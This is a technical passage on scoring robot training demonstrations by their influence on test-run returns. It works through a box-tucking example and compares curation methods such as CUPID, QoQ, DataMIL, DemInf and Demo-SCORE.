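*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study that chooses simulated demonstrations for training real robots, lists the conditions under which averaging over a finite set of rollouts gives an unbiased estimate. The parameters must be at a local minimum of the training loss with an invertible Hessian, and the losses must be smooth. The environment and the scoring rule must not depend on the parameters. The gradients must be exact, and the rollouts must be independent samples from the base policy. Rollouts from a later checkpoint would violate the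 last condition, as would a set with the failures removed.

### The scores in the box example

The simplified box policy makes only one decision, so we can compute every score by hand. It slides the box with probability $q=\tfrac{2}{3}$ and lifts it otherwise. When the weight is displaced, sliding returns $-1$ and lifting returns $+1$. The expected return is therefore $J=1-2q=-\tfrac{1}{3}$, and its slope with respect to $q$ is $-2$.

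A sliding demonstration has the penalty $-\log q$, with slope $-1/q=-1.5$. A lifting demonstration has the penalty $-\log(1-q)$, with slope $1/(1-q)=3$. The second derivative of the average loss is $\tfrac{1}{q(1-q)}=4.5$. The definition then gives

$$\Psi(\text{slide})=-\frac{(-2)(-1.5)}{4.5}=-\frac{2}{3},\qquad \Psi(\text{lift})=-\frac{(-2)(3)}{4.5}=+\frac{4}{3}.$$

This calculation uses the slope of $J$, which an engineer would not know. The route through action influences needs only the policy, the demonstrations and the observed returns:

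| | Sliding demonstration | Lifting demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Action influence on a rollout that slides (probability 2/3, return −1) | +0.5 | −1 |
| Action influence on a rollout that lifts (probability 1/3, return +1) | −1 | +2 |
| Performance influence | −2/3 | +4/3 |

For the sliding demonstration, the average is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)(0.5)+\tfrac{1}{3}(+1)(-1)=-\tfrac{2}{3}$, the same as before. Half of this score comes from failed slides, which the demonstration makes more likely, and half from successful lifts, which it makes less likely.

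Removing a demonstration changes $J$ by about $-\Psi/120$, so removing one slide should raise $J$ by $0.00556$. Refitting the policy exactly on the remaining 79 slides and 40 lifts lowers $q$ to $79/119$ and raises $J$ by $0.00560$. Removing one lift should lower $J$ by $0.0111$, and the exact figure is $0.0112$. Because $J$ is twice the success rate minus one, removing one slide raises the success rate by only about 0.28 percentage points.

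The 120 scores add up to zero and there are half as many lifts as slides, so each lift scores twice as far above zero as each slide scores below it. The scores would add up to zero for any policy at the exact minimum of its training loss, because the gradients of the demonstrations' penalties cancel there. A negative score therefore means that a demonstration helps less than the set's average, and even a flawless set will contain negative scores unless all the scores are zero, as they would be here if every rollout had the same return. An engineer who repeatedly removed every demonstration with a negative score and retrained might not reach a natural stopping point.

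If failures returned $0$ instead of $-1$, the exact scores would halve to $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ and $+\tfrac{2}{3}$ and keep their order, but failed rollouts would contribute nothing to the estimate. Agia and colleagues found that this version also works, though it may need more rollouts.

### From scores to a choice of data

With a real policy, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the base policy $m$ times in the conditions of interest, saving every observation, every action and the final return. Agia and colleagues used 100 rollouts in simulation and 25 on the real arm.
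2. Compute the gradient of the action's log-probability at each saved step.
3. Compute the gradient of the penalty at each demonstrated step, and use these gradients to approximate the Hessian.
4. Combine the two sets of gradients into action influences, add them up for each demonstration and rollout, multiply by $R(\tau)/H$, and average over the rollouts.

Taken literally, the fourth step requires a very large computation. If every rollout and demonstration in the box task had 200 timesteps, 25 rollouts and 120 demonstrations would produce 120 million pairs of timesteps. Zhu and colleagues point out that one can add up the gradients within each rollout and each demonstration before multiplying, because the formula is linear in both. This gives the same scores with only 3,000 pairs.

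The factor $1/H$ assumes that all demonstrations are equally long. When lengths vary, ordinary training gives every step the same weight, so a long demonstration affects the policy more than a short one. Agia and colleagues show that the score is then a plain sum over steps, without the factor. Xu and colleagues instead divide the sum by each demonstration's own length, which gives its average influence per step. The two rules can rank demonstrations differently. For example, a demonstration of 100 steps with an average influence of 0.010 per step has a higher average than one of 200 steps with 0.008 per step, but a lower sum (1.0 versus 1.6). The sum is the better estimate of the effect of removing a whole demonstration.

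Dividing a demonstration's score by its length cannot change the score's sign, so it would not make a harmful demonstration look helpful. When Zhu and colleagues apply the method to a real robot, they also average over the steps of each rollout. This gives each step of a short rollout more weight than each step of a long one, which could change a score's sign if failures tend to last longer than successes.

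To filter a training set $D$, the engineer scores every demonstration and removes the $k$ with the lowest performance influence. To extend the set, the engineer scores a pool of new demonstrations against the same rollouts and adds the $k$ with the highest influence. Both rules assume that the effects of single demonstrations add up, which becomes less accurate as $k$ grows. The method doesn't determine $k$, so the engineer has to choose it.

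Ranking demonstrations one at a time ignores redundancy. For example, with three successful rollouts and three demonstrations, two of the demonstrations might be near copies that each raise the log-probability of the first rollout by 3, while the other raises that of the second rollout by 2.9. An engineer who keeps the two highest-scoring demonstrations will keep both copies. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues record each demonstration's influence on each rollout separately, and give a bonus to candidates whose pattern of influence differs from those already chosen. In their experiments on transfer between two simulators, this raised the success rate by an average of 2.1 percentage points over ranking by score alone, and by 3.0 points when they kept at most a quarter of the candidates. Redundancy therefore seems to lower the success rate, but not enough to make the simple ranking useless.

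Agia and colleagues also tested a variant that averages the performance ranking with a ranking by *quality*. The quality score is calculated from the most extreme action influences between a demonstration and each rollout, and is lower for demonstrations where these are erratic. Because the score doesn't use the returns, it may reduce noise in tasks that require precise movement, but it can't show which strategy fails.

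### Diffusion policies and the squared-output surrogate

The derivation needs $\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')$, the log-probability of an action. This is easy to compute for a policy that outputs a single action and trains on squared error. Zhu and colleagues treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, so the squared error is the negative log-likelihood up to a scale and a constant. The log-probability is harder to compute for a diffusion policy, because many denoising paths can lead from random noise to the same action, and the action's probability is an integral over all of them.

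The obvious substitute for the log-likelihood is the policy's training loss, which is closely related to a bound on it. This *denoising loss* is the average of $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise mixed into an action and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise. Researchers had already used this loss to trace generated images back to training images, but Agia and colleagues found that it worked poorly for robots. The demonstrated steps with the highest estimated influence on a rollout step rarely resembled that step.

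They replaced it with a function from Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, the squared size of the network's output:

$$\ell_{\text{square}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2\big].$$

This seems an odd choice, because it doesn't compare the prediction with anything. The gradients show how it differs from the denoising loss:

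$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^{\top}\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{square}}=\mathbb{E}\big[2\,\epsilon_\theta^{\top}\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta\big].$$

The gradients of the denoising loss and the surrogate both contain $\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$, which describes how the network's output changes with its weights. The first gradient multiplies this term by the prediction error, and the second multiplies it by the prediction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that multiplying by the prediction preserves more of the term's information.

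They tested this by retraining image generators on random subsets of the data and comparing the predicted order of the resulting losses with the actual order. For images generated by a model trained on two classes of small photographs, the rank correlation was 0.12 with the denoising loss and 0.23 with the surrogate. For held-out photographs, it was 0.20 and 0.31. The surrogate is clearly better, but even its higher correlation of 0.31 is low.

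Nobody has fully explained why the surrogate works. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) attributes the weakness of the denoising loss to noise entering both the network's input and the target, which makes the gradient unreliable without much averaging. This can't be the whole explanation, since in Zheng and colleagues' experiments the surrogate did better with 10 noise levels than the denoising loss did with 1,000. They also found that multiplying $\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$ by the random noise alone worked better than multiplying it by the prediction error. They describe their design as theoretically unjustified.

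*Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) analyses how far the model's output distribution moves when a training example is removed, and gives some theoretical support for using the surrogate instead of the denoising loss. It also identifies a weakness in the surrogate, which is that squaring reduces the output to a single number and discards what happened in each dimension. The method it proposes keeps the dimensions separate. According to Agia and colleagues, this is more accurate, but the computation grows with the size of the output, whereas the surrogate needs one gradient per step. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) take a more principled approach, using approximations to the Hessian designed for diffusion models. They report better results than earlier methods on the same kind of retraining test. An engineer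 could use either method in place of the surrogate, since the formula for performance influence works with any estimate of the action influence.

The version that Agia and colleagues used puts the surrogate in both places, for the rollout step and for the demonstrated step:

$$\Psi_{a\text{-inf}}\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\approx\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{square}}(s',a')^{\top}\,H_{\text{square}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{square}}(s,a).$$

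$H_{\text{square}}$ is a Gauss-Newton matrix built from the training gradients. For each step, they average the gradient over 64 random draws of the noise and its level, then compress it to 4,000 numbers with TRAK. They use one checkpoint, but expect that averaging over several independently trained models, as TRAK allows, would make the scores more accurate.

The score is essentially a measure of similarity between two gradients. A rollout step that exactly repeats a demonstrated step always gets a positive influence from it, as it should, because giving a demonstrated action extra weight should make that action more likely. But no derivation connects the size of the score to a change in probability. The decomposition into return-weighted action influences is a theorem. The squared output has partial theoretical support at best, and relying on one checkpoint is a compromise to save computing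 time.

The substitution also removes some properties of the exact scores. Averaging over more rollouts still reduces the noise, but the average no longer has to converge to the derivative of $J$. Training did not minimise $\ell_{\text{square}}$, so the scores need not add up to zero, and an engineer can't read $-\Psi/|D|$ as a predicted change in return. Agia and colleagues reply that filtering only requires harmful demonstrations to rank below helpful ones. In the box example, slides must score lower than lifts, but the scores themselves can be inaccurate.

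### Scaling to a policy with 3.3 billion parameters

Scoring the data for one small policy takes about as long as training it, but becomes impractical for large policies that learn many tasks together. Xu and colleagues applied the approach to $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters from Physical Intelligence. Their simulated data set has 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks, about 560,500 steps in total. They estimate that scoring it without shortcuts would take 8,054.6 GPU-hours, or about 11 months on a single graphics card.

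Nearly all of that time, 8,004.6 hours, goes into computing and compressing the gradients. The gradient at each step has 3.3 billion entries, and a random matrix that compresses it to 4,096 entries would itself have about 13.5 trillion. Even GPUs with 140 gigabytes of memory could process only one step at a time.

Xu and colleagues avoid constructing the full gradient. In a linear layer of a network, the gradient for one training step is the product of two much shorter vectors: the layer's input $x$ and the error signal $\delta$ that reaches its output during training. They compress the two vectors separately and multiply the results:

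$$\bar g=(P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\delta)\,(x^{\top}P_{\text{in}}),$$

where $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are small random matrices. As an illustration, take a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, whose gradient has 4 million entries. Compressing it directly to 4,096 numbers takes about 16 billion multiplications. Compressing $x$ and $\delta$ to 64 numbers each and then multiplying them also gives $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers, but takes only about 260,000 multiplications. For $\pi_0$, this change cut the gradient stage to 23.2 GPU-hours.

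The other shortcut speeds up inverting the Hessian. The full method inverts $G^{\top}G+\lambda I$, where the rows of $G$ are the compressed gradients of all 560,500 steps and $\lambda$ is a small damping constant. Xu and colleagues use a randomised algorithm to find the $r$ directions in which the gradients vary most, with strengths $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_r$, and discard the others. Inverting the matrix then only requires dividing each remaining coordinate by $\sigma_k^2+\lambda$. This reduced the time for this stage from 50 GPU-hours to 2.5. With both shortcuts, the whole computation took 25.7 GPU-hours, about 313 times less than without them.

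| Stage | Without shortcuts (GPU-hours) | With shortcuts (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and compressing gradients | 8,004.6 | 23.2 |
| Inverting the Hessian approximation | 50.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 8,054.6 | 25.7 |

The second shortcut might discard useful information. It drops the directions in which the gradients vary least, which are the ones the full inverse weights most heavily. Many of these directions are probably noise, but some could reflect a strategy that appears in only a few demonstrations. The comparison by Xu and colleagues measures time and memory but not whether the fast and slow scores agree.

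They also had to change the surrogate, because $\pi_0$ produces actions by *flow matching*, in which the network predicts a velocity that moves random noise towards an action. For rollout steps, they use the squared size of this velocity. For demonstrated steps, their derivation uses the ordinary training loss, so a step's influence on an exact copy of itself is no longer guaranteed to be positive. The derivation also has a minus sign that their working formulas lack. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign, for example by scoring a demonstration against a rollout that closely repeats it, because the wrong sign would keep the worst demonstrations and remove the best.

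When a policy is trained on many tasks together, raw scores are not comparable across tasks, because tasks differ in length and in the size of their gradients. Xu and colleagues ranked the demonstrations from six real-robot tasks, 120 per task, in a single list and kept the top two-thirds. Three tasks retained 115, 113 and 104 demonstrations, while a bowl-stacking task retained only 13.

To solve this, they compute two scores for each demonstration, one from rollouts of its own task and one from rollouts of all the other tasks. They convert each score to a rank, rescale the ranks so that the best are close to 1 and the worst close to 0, and multiply the two. A demonstration with 0.9 for its own task and 0.5 for the others gets 0.45. A demonstration needs reasonably high scores on both to rank highly, and large gradients give a task no advantage. With this rule, the retained demonstrations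 were spread much more evenly across the six tasks.

The rule balances tasks but not strategies within a task. If tucking the box were one of the 50 tasks, the demonstrations that slide the box could still all rank below those that lift it, and an engineer could remove many of the sliding demonstrations while keeping the task in the dataset.

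## Choosing the test runs behind the scores

All the scores for the box so far come from runs with the weight displaced. Runs with an ordinary box can reverse the ranking of the two strategies, even with the same policy, demonstrations and formula.

### Nominal and shifted runs

Suppose that sliding an ordinary box succeeds 95% of the time and lifting it 85%, perhaps because the grasp sometimes slips. With returns of $+1$ and $-1$, the average return is 0.9 for a slide and 0.7 for a lift. If $q=\tfrac{2}{3}$ is again the probability of sliding, the expected return is $J=0.9q+0.7(1-q)$, and its slope with respect to $q$ is $+0.2$. With the displaced weight, the slope was $-2$. Putting the new slope into the same formula gives

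$$\Psi(\text{slide})=-\frac{(0.2)(-1.5)}{4.5}=+0.067,\qquad \Psi(\text{lift})=-\frac{(0.2)(3)}{4.5}=-0.133.$$

The signs have reversed. In general, let $\Delta$ be the average return of a slide minus that of a lift in whatever conditions the engineer tests. At $q=\tfrac{2}{3}$, every sliding demonstration scores $\Delta/3$ and every lifting demonstration scores $-2\Delta/3$, so which demonstrations rank lowest depends only on the sign of $\Delta$.

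The next table shows what happens if the engineer removes the 40 lowest-scoring demonstrations and refits the policy exactly. As before, the simplifying assumption is that every slide fails and every lift succeeds when the weight is displaced.

| Runs used for scoring | Demonstrations removed | Success with ordinary box | Success with displaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91.7% | 33% |
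| Nominal | All 40 lifts | 95% | 0% |
| Displaced weight | 40 of the 80 slides | 90% | 50% |

The nominal scores are accurate. Removing the lifts does raise success with ordinary boxes by about three percentage points, but it also removes every example of the strategy that works when the weight moves.

If the robot will meet both kinds of box, the better strategy depends on how common each kind is. When a share $w$ of the boxes have a displaced weight, sliding succeeds with probability $0.95(1-w)$ and lifting with probability $0.85(1-w)+w$. Lifting is better once $w$ exceeds $1/11$, or about 9%. A fairly rare shift can therefore make the nominally better strategy worse overall if that strategy always fails under the shift.

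Nominal and shifted conditions sometimes favour the same data. A recording in which the demonstrator fumbles will probably harm the policy in both. When Xu and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 10% of their simulated demonstrations, average success over 50 tasks rose from 43.4% to 44.7% in ordinary scenes and from 15.4% to 17.7% in heavily randomised ones. Nominal and shifted conditions favour different data when a strategy is good in one and bad in the other.

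Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they moved policies between two physics simulators. They had thousands of demonstrations from one simulator and wanted a policy for the other, so they collected their 100 scoring runs there. On one of the three tasks, the policy did worse when trained with all the demonstrations from the first simulator than when trained without them. The best subset chosen with the scores beat the full set by 5.8 to 10.2 percentage points, depending on the task.

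### Several shifts at once

Suppose some boxes are too heavy for the gripper but still slide well, so that every lift fails and every slide succeeds. Now $\Delta=+2$, and the scores are the exact opposite of those for the displaced weight:

| Test condition | Sliding demonstration | Lifting demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | +0.067 | −0.133 |
| Displaced weight | −0.667 | +1.333 |
| Heavy box | +0.667 | −1.333 |
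| Displaced weight and heavy box, pooled equally | 0 | 0 |

Pooling the runs from the two shifts gives every demonstration a score of zero, although each one has a large effect under both. An engineer who saw only the pooled scores couldn't tell these demonstrations from ones that have no effect anywhere.

It is therefore better to compute the scores separately for each condition. This takes no extra computation, because a score is an average over runs, and the engineer can later combine the separate scores with any weights. Pooling the runs instead weights each condition by how many runs of it happen to exist. For example, pooled scores from 240 runs with ordinary boxes and 10 with a displaced weight would favour sliding. That is right on average if 4% of the boxes in deployment have a displaced weight, but wrong if most of them do.

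A weighted average works when the engineer knows roughly how often each condition will occur and can accept failures in the rarer ones. If 60% of boxes have a displaced weight and 40% are too heavy to lift, the average favours a policy that always lifts. That policy succeeds with 60% of boxes but never with a heavy one.

The engineer can instead aim to raise the lowest success rate across the conditions. The derivative of the lowest expected return is the derivative in whichever condition currently has the lowest expected return, so the engineer can use the scores from that condition. The base policy succeeds with 33% of displaced weights and 67% of heavy boxes, so the displaced weight is the worst condition. Removing 40 slides leaves equal numbers of slides and lifts, and both success rates become 50%.

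Other rules that look similar can have the opposite effect. One gives each demonstration its own lowest score across the conditions, on the reasoning that a good demonstration should do no harm anywhere. Another, which Xu and colleagues use to balance tasks, multiplies a demonstration's rescaled ranks. The table compares the rules when the engineer removes 40 demonstrations. Tied demonstrations share their average rank.

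| Rule | Slide | Lift | Removed | Success, displaced weight | Success, heavy box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0 | 0 | No preference | – | – |
| Score in the worst condition | −0.67 | +1.33 | 40 slides | 50% | 50% |
| Each demonstration's lowest score | −0.67 | −1.33 | 40 lifts | 0% | 100% |
| Product of ranks | 0.22 | 0.13 | 40 lifts | 0% | 100% |

The last two rules remove the lifts because there are fewer lifts than slides. A lift has twice as much influence as a slide, whether positive or negative, so its lowest score is lower. The product of ranks favours the 80 slides because they fill the middle of the ranking even in the condition where they do worse. Xu and colleagues designed their rule for different tasks, and reusing it for different shifts of one task would be a mistake.

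Even the worst-condition rule needs care, because the worst condition can change as the engineer removes data. Removing 60 slides instead of 40 would lower success with the heavy box to 33%, no better than the original worst case. The engineer should retrain and test in every condition before removing more data.

No mix of these demonstrations can succeed more than half the time in both conditions, because the policy's observations don't show which box it has. When two conditions give strongly opposed scores, removing data raises success in one only by lowering it in the other. To do better in both, the robot needs demonstrations of a third strategy or a sensor that can distinguish the boxes.

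### Scoring against held-out demonstrations

Some methods avoid test runs by attributing the loss on held-out demonstrations. *Quality over Quantity*, whose method is called QoQ, compares every training step $(s,a)$ with every step in a small validation set $V$ of recordings that show the desired behaviour:

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in V}\; g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a),\qquad g(s,a)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert}.$$

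QoQ scores each training step by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the closest gradient in the validation set. It then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps those with the highest averages. It leaves out the inverse Hessian to save computation, although Koh and Liang's digit experiment showed that this term can change which examples count as harmful.

QoQ takes the maximum over validation steps because most comparisons between steps are irrelevant. A validation step in which the arm carries an object is little help in judging whether a training step is a good grasp, so averaging over all validation steps adds noise. QoQ scores whole demonstrations because selecting single steps produced too many grasps and too few approaches. On a real banana-grasping task, replacing either choice lowered the policy's success rate.

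The main experiments test whether QoQ can separate successful recordings from failed ones. In simulation, the training set had 100 recordings of a robot putting a can in the correct bin and 100 of it failing, and the validation set had 10 successes. A policy trained on the half that QoQ selected succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method, which selects data by visual motion. In the banana task, with 60 successful and 40 failed recordings, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

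These gains are large, but the test setup partly favored QoQ. The researchers kept as many recordings as there were true successes, a number an engineer may not know. In simulation, they also removed the approach to the can from QoQ's validation recordings because successes and failures shared it. The box task is harder in one respect because all its demonstrations succeed.

Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, start from a large pool of old recordings and a handful of demonstrations of a new task. They use a *datamodel*, which predicts how well a policy would perform after training on a subset $D'$ without actually training it. Their datamodels are linear:

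$$\hat f(D')=\sum_{z\in D'}c_z,$$

where $c_z$ is the estimated contribution of example $z$. To select data, they keep the examples with the largest contributions.

For small policies, they estimated the contributions by regression. They trained 10,000 policies, each on a random tenth of the data, measured each policy's performance, and fitted the $c_z$ to the results. For larger policies, they used *metagradients*, which are derivatives of the final performance with respect to the weight of each training example, calculated by working backward through the training steps. To reduce computation, they worked back through only the last 100 steps.

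Running thousands of policies on a real robot is impractical, so Dass and colleagues replace the success rate with the negative of the loss on held-out demonstrations of the new task. They acknowledge that this loss is "often a noisy predictor of performance in robotics". To test it, they fitted datamodels to the loss and to actual success on four simulated tasks, then trained on the top tenth of the data as ranked by each datamodel. Final success was only slightly lower with the loss-based ranking. The data pool mixed expert recordings with clumsy ones from a partly trained agent, so the loss mainly had to distinguish relevant, competent behaviour from the rest.

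The gains varied a lot between benchmarks. On ten simulated household tasks, *DataMIL* averaged 37.8%, compared with 36.4% for the best competing method, and it came first on only two of the ten. On real robots, selecting from up to 24 public datasets, it averaged 61.0% across four settings, compared with 40.0%. One of those settings used a type of robot that appeared in none of the datasets. Each setting's result comes from one trained policy and 14 to 39 test runs, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the average difference is large.

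Held-out demonstrations are enough when they show the behaviour the robot will need in deployment. Suppose a person records ten demonstrations with the weight displaced and lifts the box every time. Increasing the training weight of a sliding demonstration raises the loss on these recordings at a rate of 1, while increasing that of a lifting demonstration lowers it at a rate of 2. The action influences on a rollout that lifts have the same values with opposite signs, so attributing the loss on these recordings is equivalent to attributing rollouts that all lift and succeed.

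If the held-out demonstrations come from ordinary conditions, these methods have the same weakness as validation loss, which rewards a policy for matching the demonstrators' mix of strategies. With an exact 2:1 mix, ordinary influence scores are all zero, as before. With ten randomly chosen held-out demonstrations, the scores favour whichever strategy is over-represented relative to that mix, so they favour sliding if seven of the ten are slides and lifting if only six are. QoQ doesn't help either. In the one-decision example, every slide perfectly matches a held-out slide and every lift a held-out lift, so all 120 demonstrations get the top score of 1.

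*Quality over Quantity* also describes a version that scores the training data against successful and failed rollouts separately, weights each score by the number of rollouts, and subtracts the failure score. On a cabinet-opening task, the base policy succeeded in 5 of 20 rollouts, and a policy trained on the selected data did better than one trained on all the data. With the weight displaced, this version would correctly favour lifting. With ordinary boxes, it might not penalise lifting more than sliding, even though lifting fails more often. The maximum ignores frequency, so one failed slide is enough to give every slide the same penalty as every lift.

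Recording new demonstrations and running the base policy both require the engineer to reproduce the shift. Demonstrations give direct evidence of a working strategy, which is valuable if the base policy always fails, and the engineer can also train on them. But recording them requires a person who can find that strategy, while running the base policy does not.

With a good simulator, one could also fit a datamodel to success under the shift itself. This could help when the base policy always slides the box. About 6% of random sets of 12 box demonstrations contain more lifts than slides, so some policies trained on these sets would probably lift, although 12 demonstrations may be too few to learn either strategy well.

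### Producing the shift and recording the runs

$\Delta$ is close to zero when the shift is too weak or too strong. If the displaced weight is too light, slides rarely fail. If the box is so awkward that lifting fails as well, the scores give no reason to prefer either strategy. A sensible approach is to start with a small displacement and increase it until the base policy begins to fail regularly. The engineer should also test likely combinations of shifts, since LIBERO-Pro2.0 found that two shifts that are harmless separately can cause failure together.

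On a real arm, a limit on contact force can stop a run before anything breaks, and the engineer can count the stopped run as a failure. Slowing the arm is less suitable because it changes how the box responds and might hide the failure.

Simulation removes the danger and most of the labour. Xu and colleagues list the cost of real-robot runs as one of the main limits on their method. But simulators differ from reality, and Zhu and colleagues' results show that even the differences between two simulators can change which demonstrations help. Before moving the simulated weight and relying on the resulting scores, the engineer should check that the policy uses the same strategies in simulation as on the real robot and succeeds about as often under nominal conditions.

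Returns of $+1$ and $-1$ are a good default, but Zhu and colleagues kept only successful runs in their real-robot experiments, ten per task, and gave each a return of $+1$. Dropping failures, like giving them a return of $0$, keeps the exact scores in the same order in expectation. Training on the data they selected gave an average success rate of 85.8% across three tasks, compared with 25.8% for training on all the simulated demonstrations. But if a policy never succeeds, this method leaves no runs to compute scores from.

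Subtracting the average return from each run's return is a common way to reduce noise in reinforcement learning, but it has a similar problem. If every run fails, each return becomes zero, and so does every score.

Partial credit also affects the scores. Dass and colleagues counted a partly closed drawer as half a success in their evaluations. If the engineer did the same for a box that slides halfway under the shelf and jams, the run's return would be $0$ instead of $-1$. If every slide ended this way, $\Delta$ would change from $-2$ to $-1$ and all the scores would halve. Half credit is reasonable if a half-tucked box is worth something, but not if it blocks the shelf. The engineer should settle such rules before the runs begin.

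For each run, the engineer needs to save the following:

- the observations exactly as the policy received them, and the commands it issued, since the arm's actual motion may differ from its commands under a shift
- the return, and the reason for any failure
- the test condition and the starting position of the object
- the policy checkpoint
- the strategy the robot used, if a person can recognise it

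Using the same starting positions in every condition makes the comparison fairer. Dass and colleagues compared policies this way, using 17 fixed placements of the object in one task. Zhu and colleagues also keep the scoring runs separate from the runs used to test the retrained policy.

Each demonstration's influence on each run is also worth saving before it is multiplied by the returns. For the box, this is a table of only 3,000 numbers per condition. With it, the engineer can change the return for a jammed box or the weight given to heavy boxes and recompute every score in seconds.

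## The box-tucking experiment, where every test run failed at first

The box example comes from TuckBox, an experiment in which Agia and colleagues computed their scores from failed runs alone. The retrained robot still succeeded in more than four out of five attempts, and they conclude that their method "does not require observing successes". The improvement is large and almost certainly real. But the failed runs contained no evidence that lifting would work, and when every possible run fails, the exact performance influence of every demonstration is zero, so something else must have produced the ranking.

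### Set-up and results

Agia and colleagues tested both kinds of curation with a diffusion policy on a Franka FR3 arm, which had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf using a single colour camera. For filtering, they trained the base policy on a random 90% of the 120 demonstrations, removed about two thirds of those and retrained on the rest. For selection, they started with a random 40% and added the highest-scoring demonstrations from the remainder.

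The amount they filtered suited the problem well. A random nine tenths of the demonstrations contains about 36 lifts, and removing two thirds of that subset leaves about 36 demonstrations, so a perfect ranking would leave almost only lifts. An engineer who didn't know the mix of demonstrations would have had to guess how many to remove.

With the weight displaced, the base policy slid the box and failed every time. Agia and colleagues gave each curation method 25 runs for scoring and used another 25 to measure each retrained policy's success rate. After curation with performance influence, the robot lifted the box much more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. An oracle that used the strategy labels to choose lifts ahead of slides did about as well.

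Twenty-five runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 64% to 95% for 21 successes (84%), and 69% to 97% for 22 successes (88%). A policy with no successes could still have a true success rate of about 11%, since it would then fail all 25 runs about 5% of the time. These ranges are too far apart for luck to explain the improvement. The comparison with the oracle is much less certain, because two policies with 25 runs each would need to differ by about 20 percentage points to be distinguished from chance. The intervals also cover only the variation between runs of one trained policy, not the variation from repeating the training with another random seed.

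The scoring runs and the final tests used the same shift. This design is right for an engineer who knows what conditions the robot will face, but it can't show that the new policy is robust in general.

### Why other rankings kept the slides

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced DemInf, which scores demonstrations without running the policy at all. It uses the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$:

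$$I(S;A)=\mathcal{H}(A)-\mathcal{H}(A\mid S),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ stands for entropy, a measure of how varied something is. A dataset scores well if its actions vary overall but the situation largely determines each one. A demonstration's score is the average contribution of its steps.

To estimate these contributions, DemInf first compresses each observation and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers. For every recorded step, it finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest other step, counting two steps as near only if both their situations and their actions are similar. It then counts how many steps lie within that distance by situation alone and how many by action alone, and higher counts lower the score. If demonstrators act differently in nearly identical situations, the $k$-th nearest step is far away, so many steps lie within that distance by situation alone.

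This works well when the demonstrations differ in skill. On a simulated task in which a robot moves a can between bins, Hejna and colleagues improved success by more than 10% over training on all the data. On a harder task with a square nut, DemInf was the only method they tried that beat training on the full dataset. But training on all the data was slightly better when a real robot had to put a pen in a cup.

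In TuckBox, DemInf rated the lifts as lower-quality data because they vary more, and the grasp is probably why. Hejna and colleagues found that the estimated information in their nut demonstrations was lowest around the grasp, and they point out that it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper should close. Every lift includes a grasp and a release, but a slide may need neither. More fundamentally, DemInf's scores depend only on the recordings, so they don't change with the weight's position. DemInf removed slides and lifts at more similar rates, and the retrained policy went back to sliding.

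Agia and colleagues had the same problem with CUPID-QUALITY, their own variant that averages the performance ranking with a quality ranking. For a demonstration $\xi$ and $m$ rollouts, the quality score is

$$\Psi_{\text{qual}}(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\Big[\max_{(s',a')\in\tau}\min_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_{a\text{-inf}}-\min_{(s',a')\in\tau}\max_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_{a\text{-inf}}\Big].$$

The first term is low if some steps of the demonstration have strongly negative influences throughout the rollout, and the second is high if some steps have strongly positive influences, so extreme influences of either sign lower the score. On a rope-tying task with demonstrations of mixed skill, adding this score to the performance ranking improved the results further.

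With two strategies, however, averaging the rankings can cancel out the useful information. Suppose the performance ranking puts all 40 lifts above all 80 slides, and the quality ranking puts them all below. With ranks rescaled from 0 to 1, the lifts average 0.83 for performance and 0.17 for quality, and the slides average 0.33 and 0.67. Averaging the two rankings gives both groups 0.50. The real rankings were surely less extreme, but they conflicted in the same way, and the policy trained on the chosen data again defaulted to sliding.

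Demo-SCORE, a method from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), does use the results of test runs. It trains a small classifier to predict from the robot's state whether a run will succeed, then applies the classifier to every step of a demonstration and averages the predictions. It keeps the demonstration if this average exceeds the classifier's average prediction on the runs used to train it. To keep the classifier from overfitting to one policy, the method collects runs from several checkpoints and chooses the classifier that does best on runs from the last one.

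The approach works when a policy succeeds some of the time. Across six mixtures of demonstrations for the nut task, it raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4%, and it still reached 92.0% when each classifier was trained on only ten runs. On four real tasks, it raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points. In one of them, the robot had to pick a strawberry from a cluttered platter, and Demo-SCORE tended to discard demonstrations that approached the strawberry from above.

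In TuckBox, every training label for the classifier would have been "failure". Agia and colleagues could not use the classifier because it could fit those labels perfectly by predicting failure for every state, which gives no basis for preferring one demonstration to another. Their simpler baseline ranks demonstrations by their similarity to successful runs, so with no successes it gives every demonstration a score of zero.

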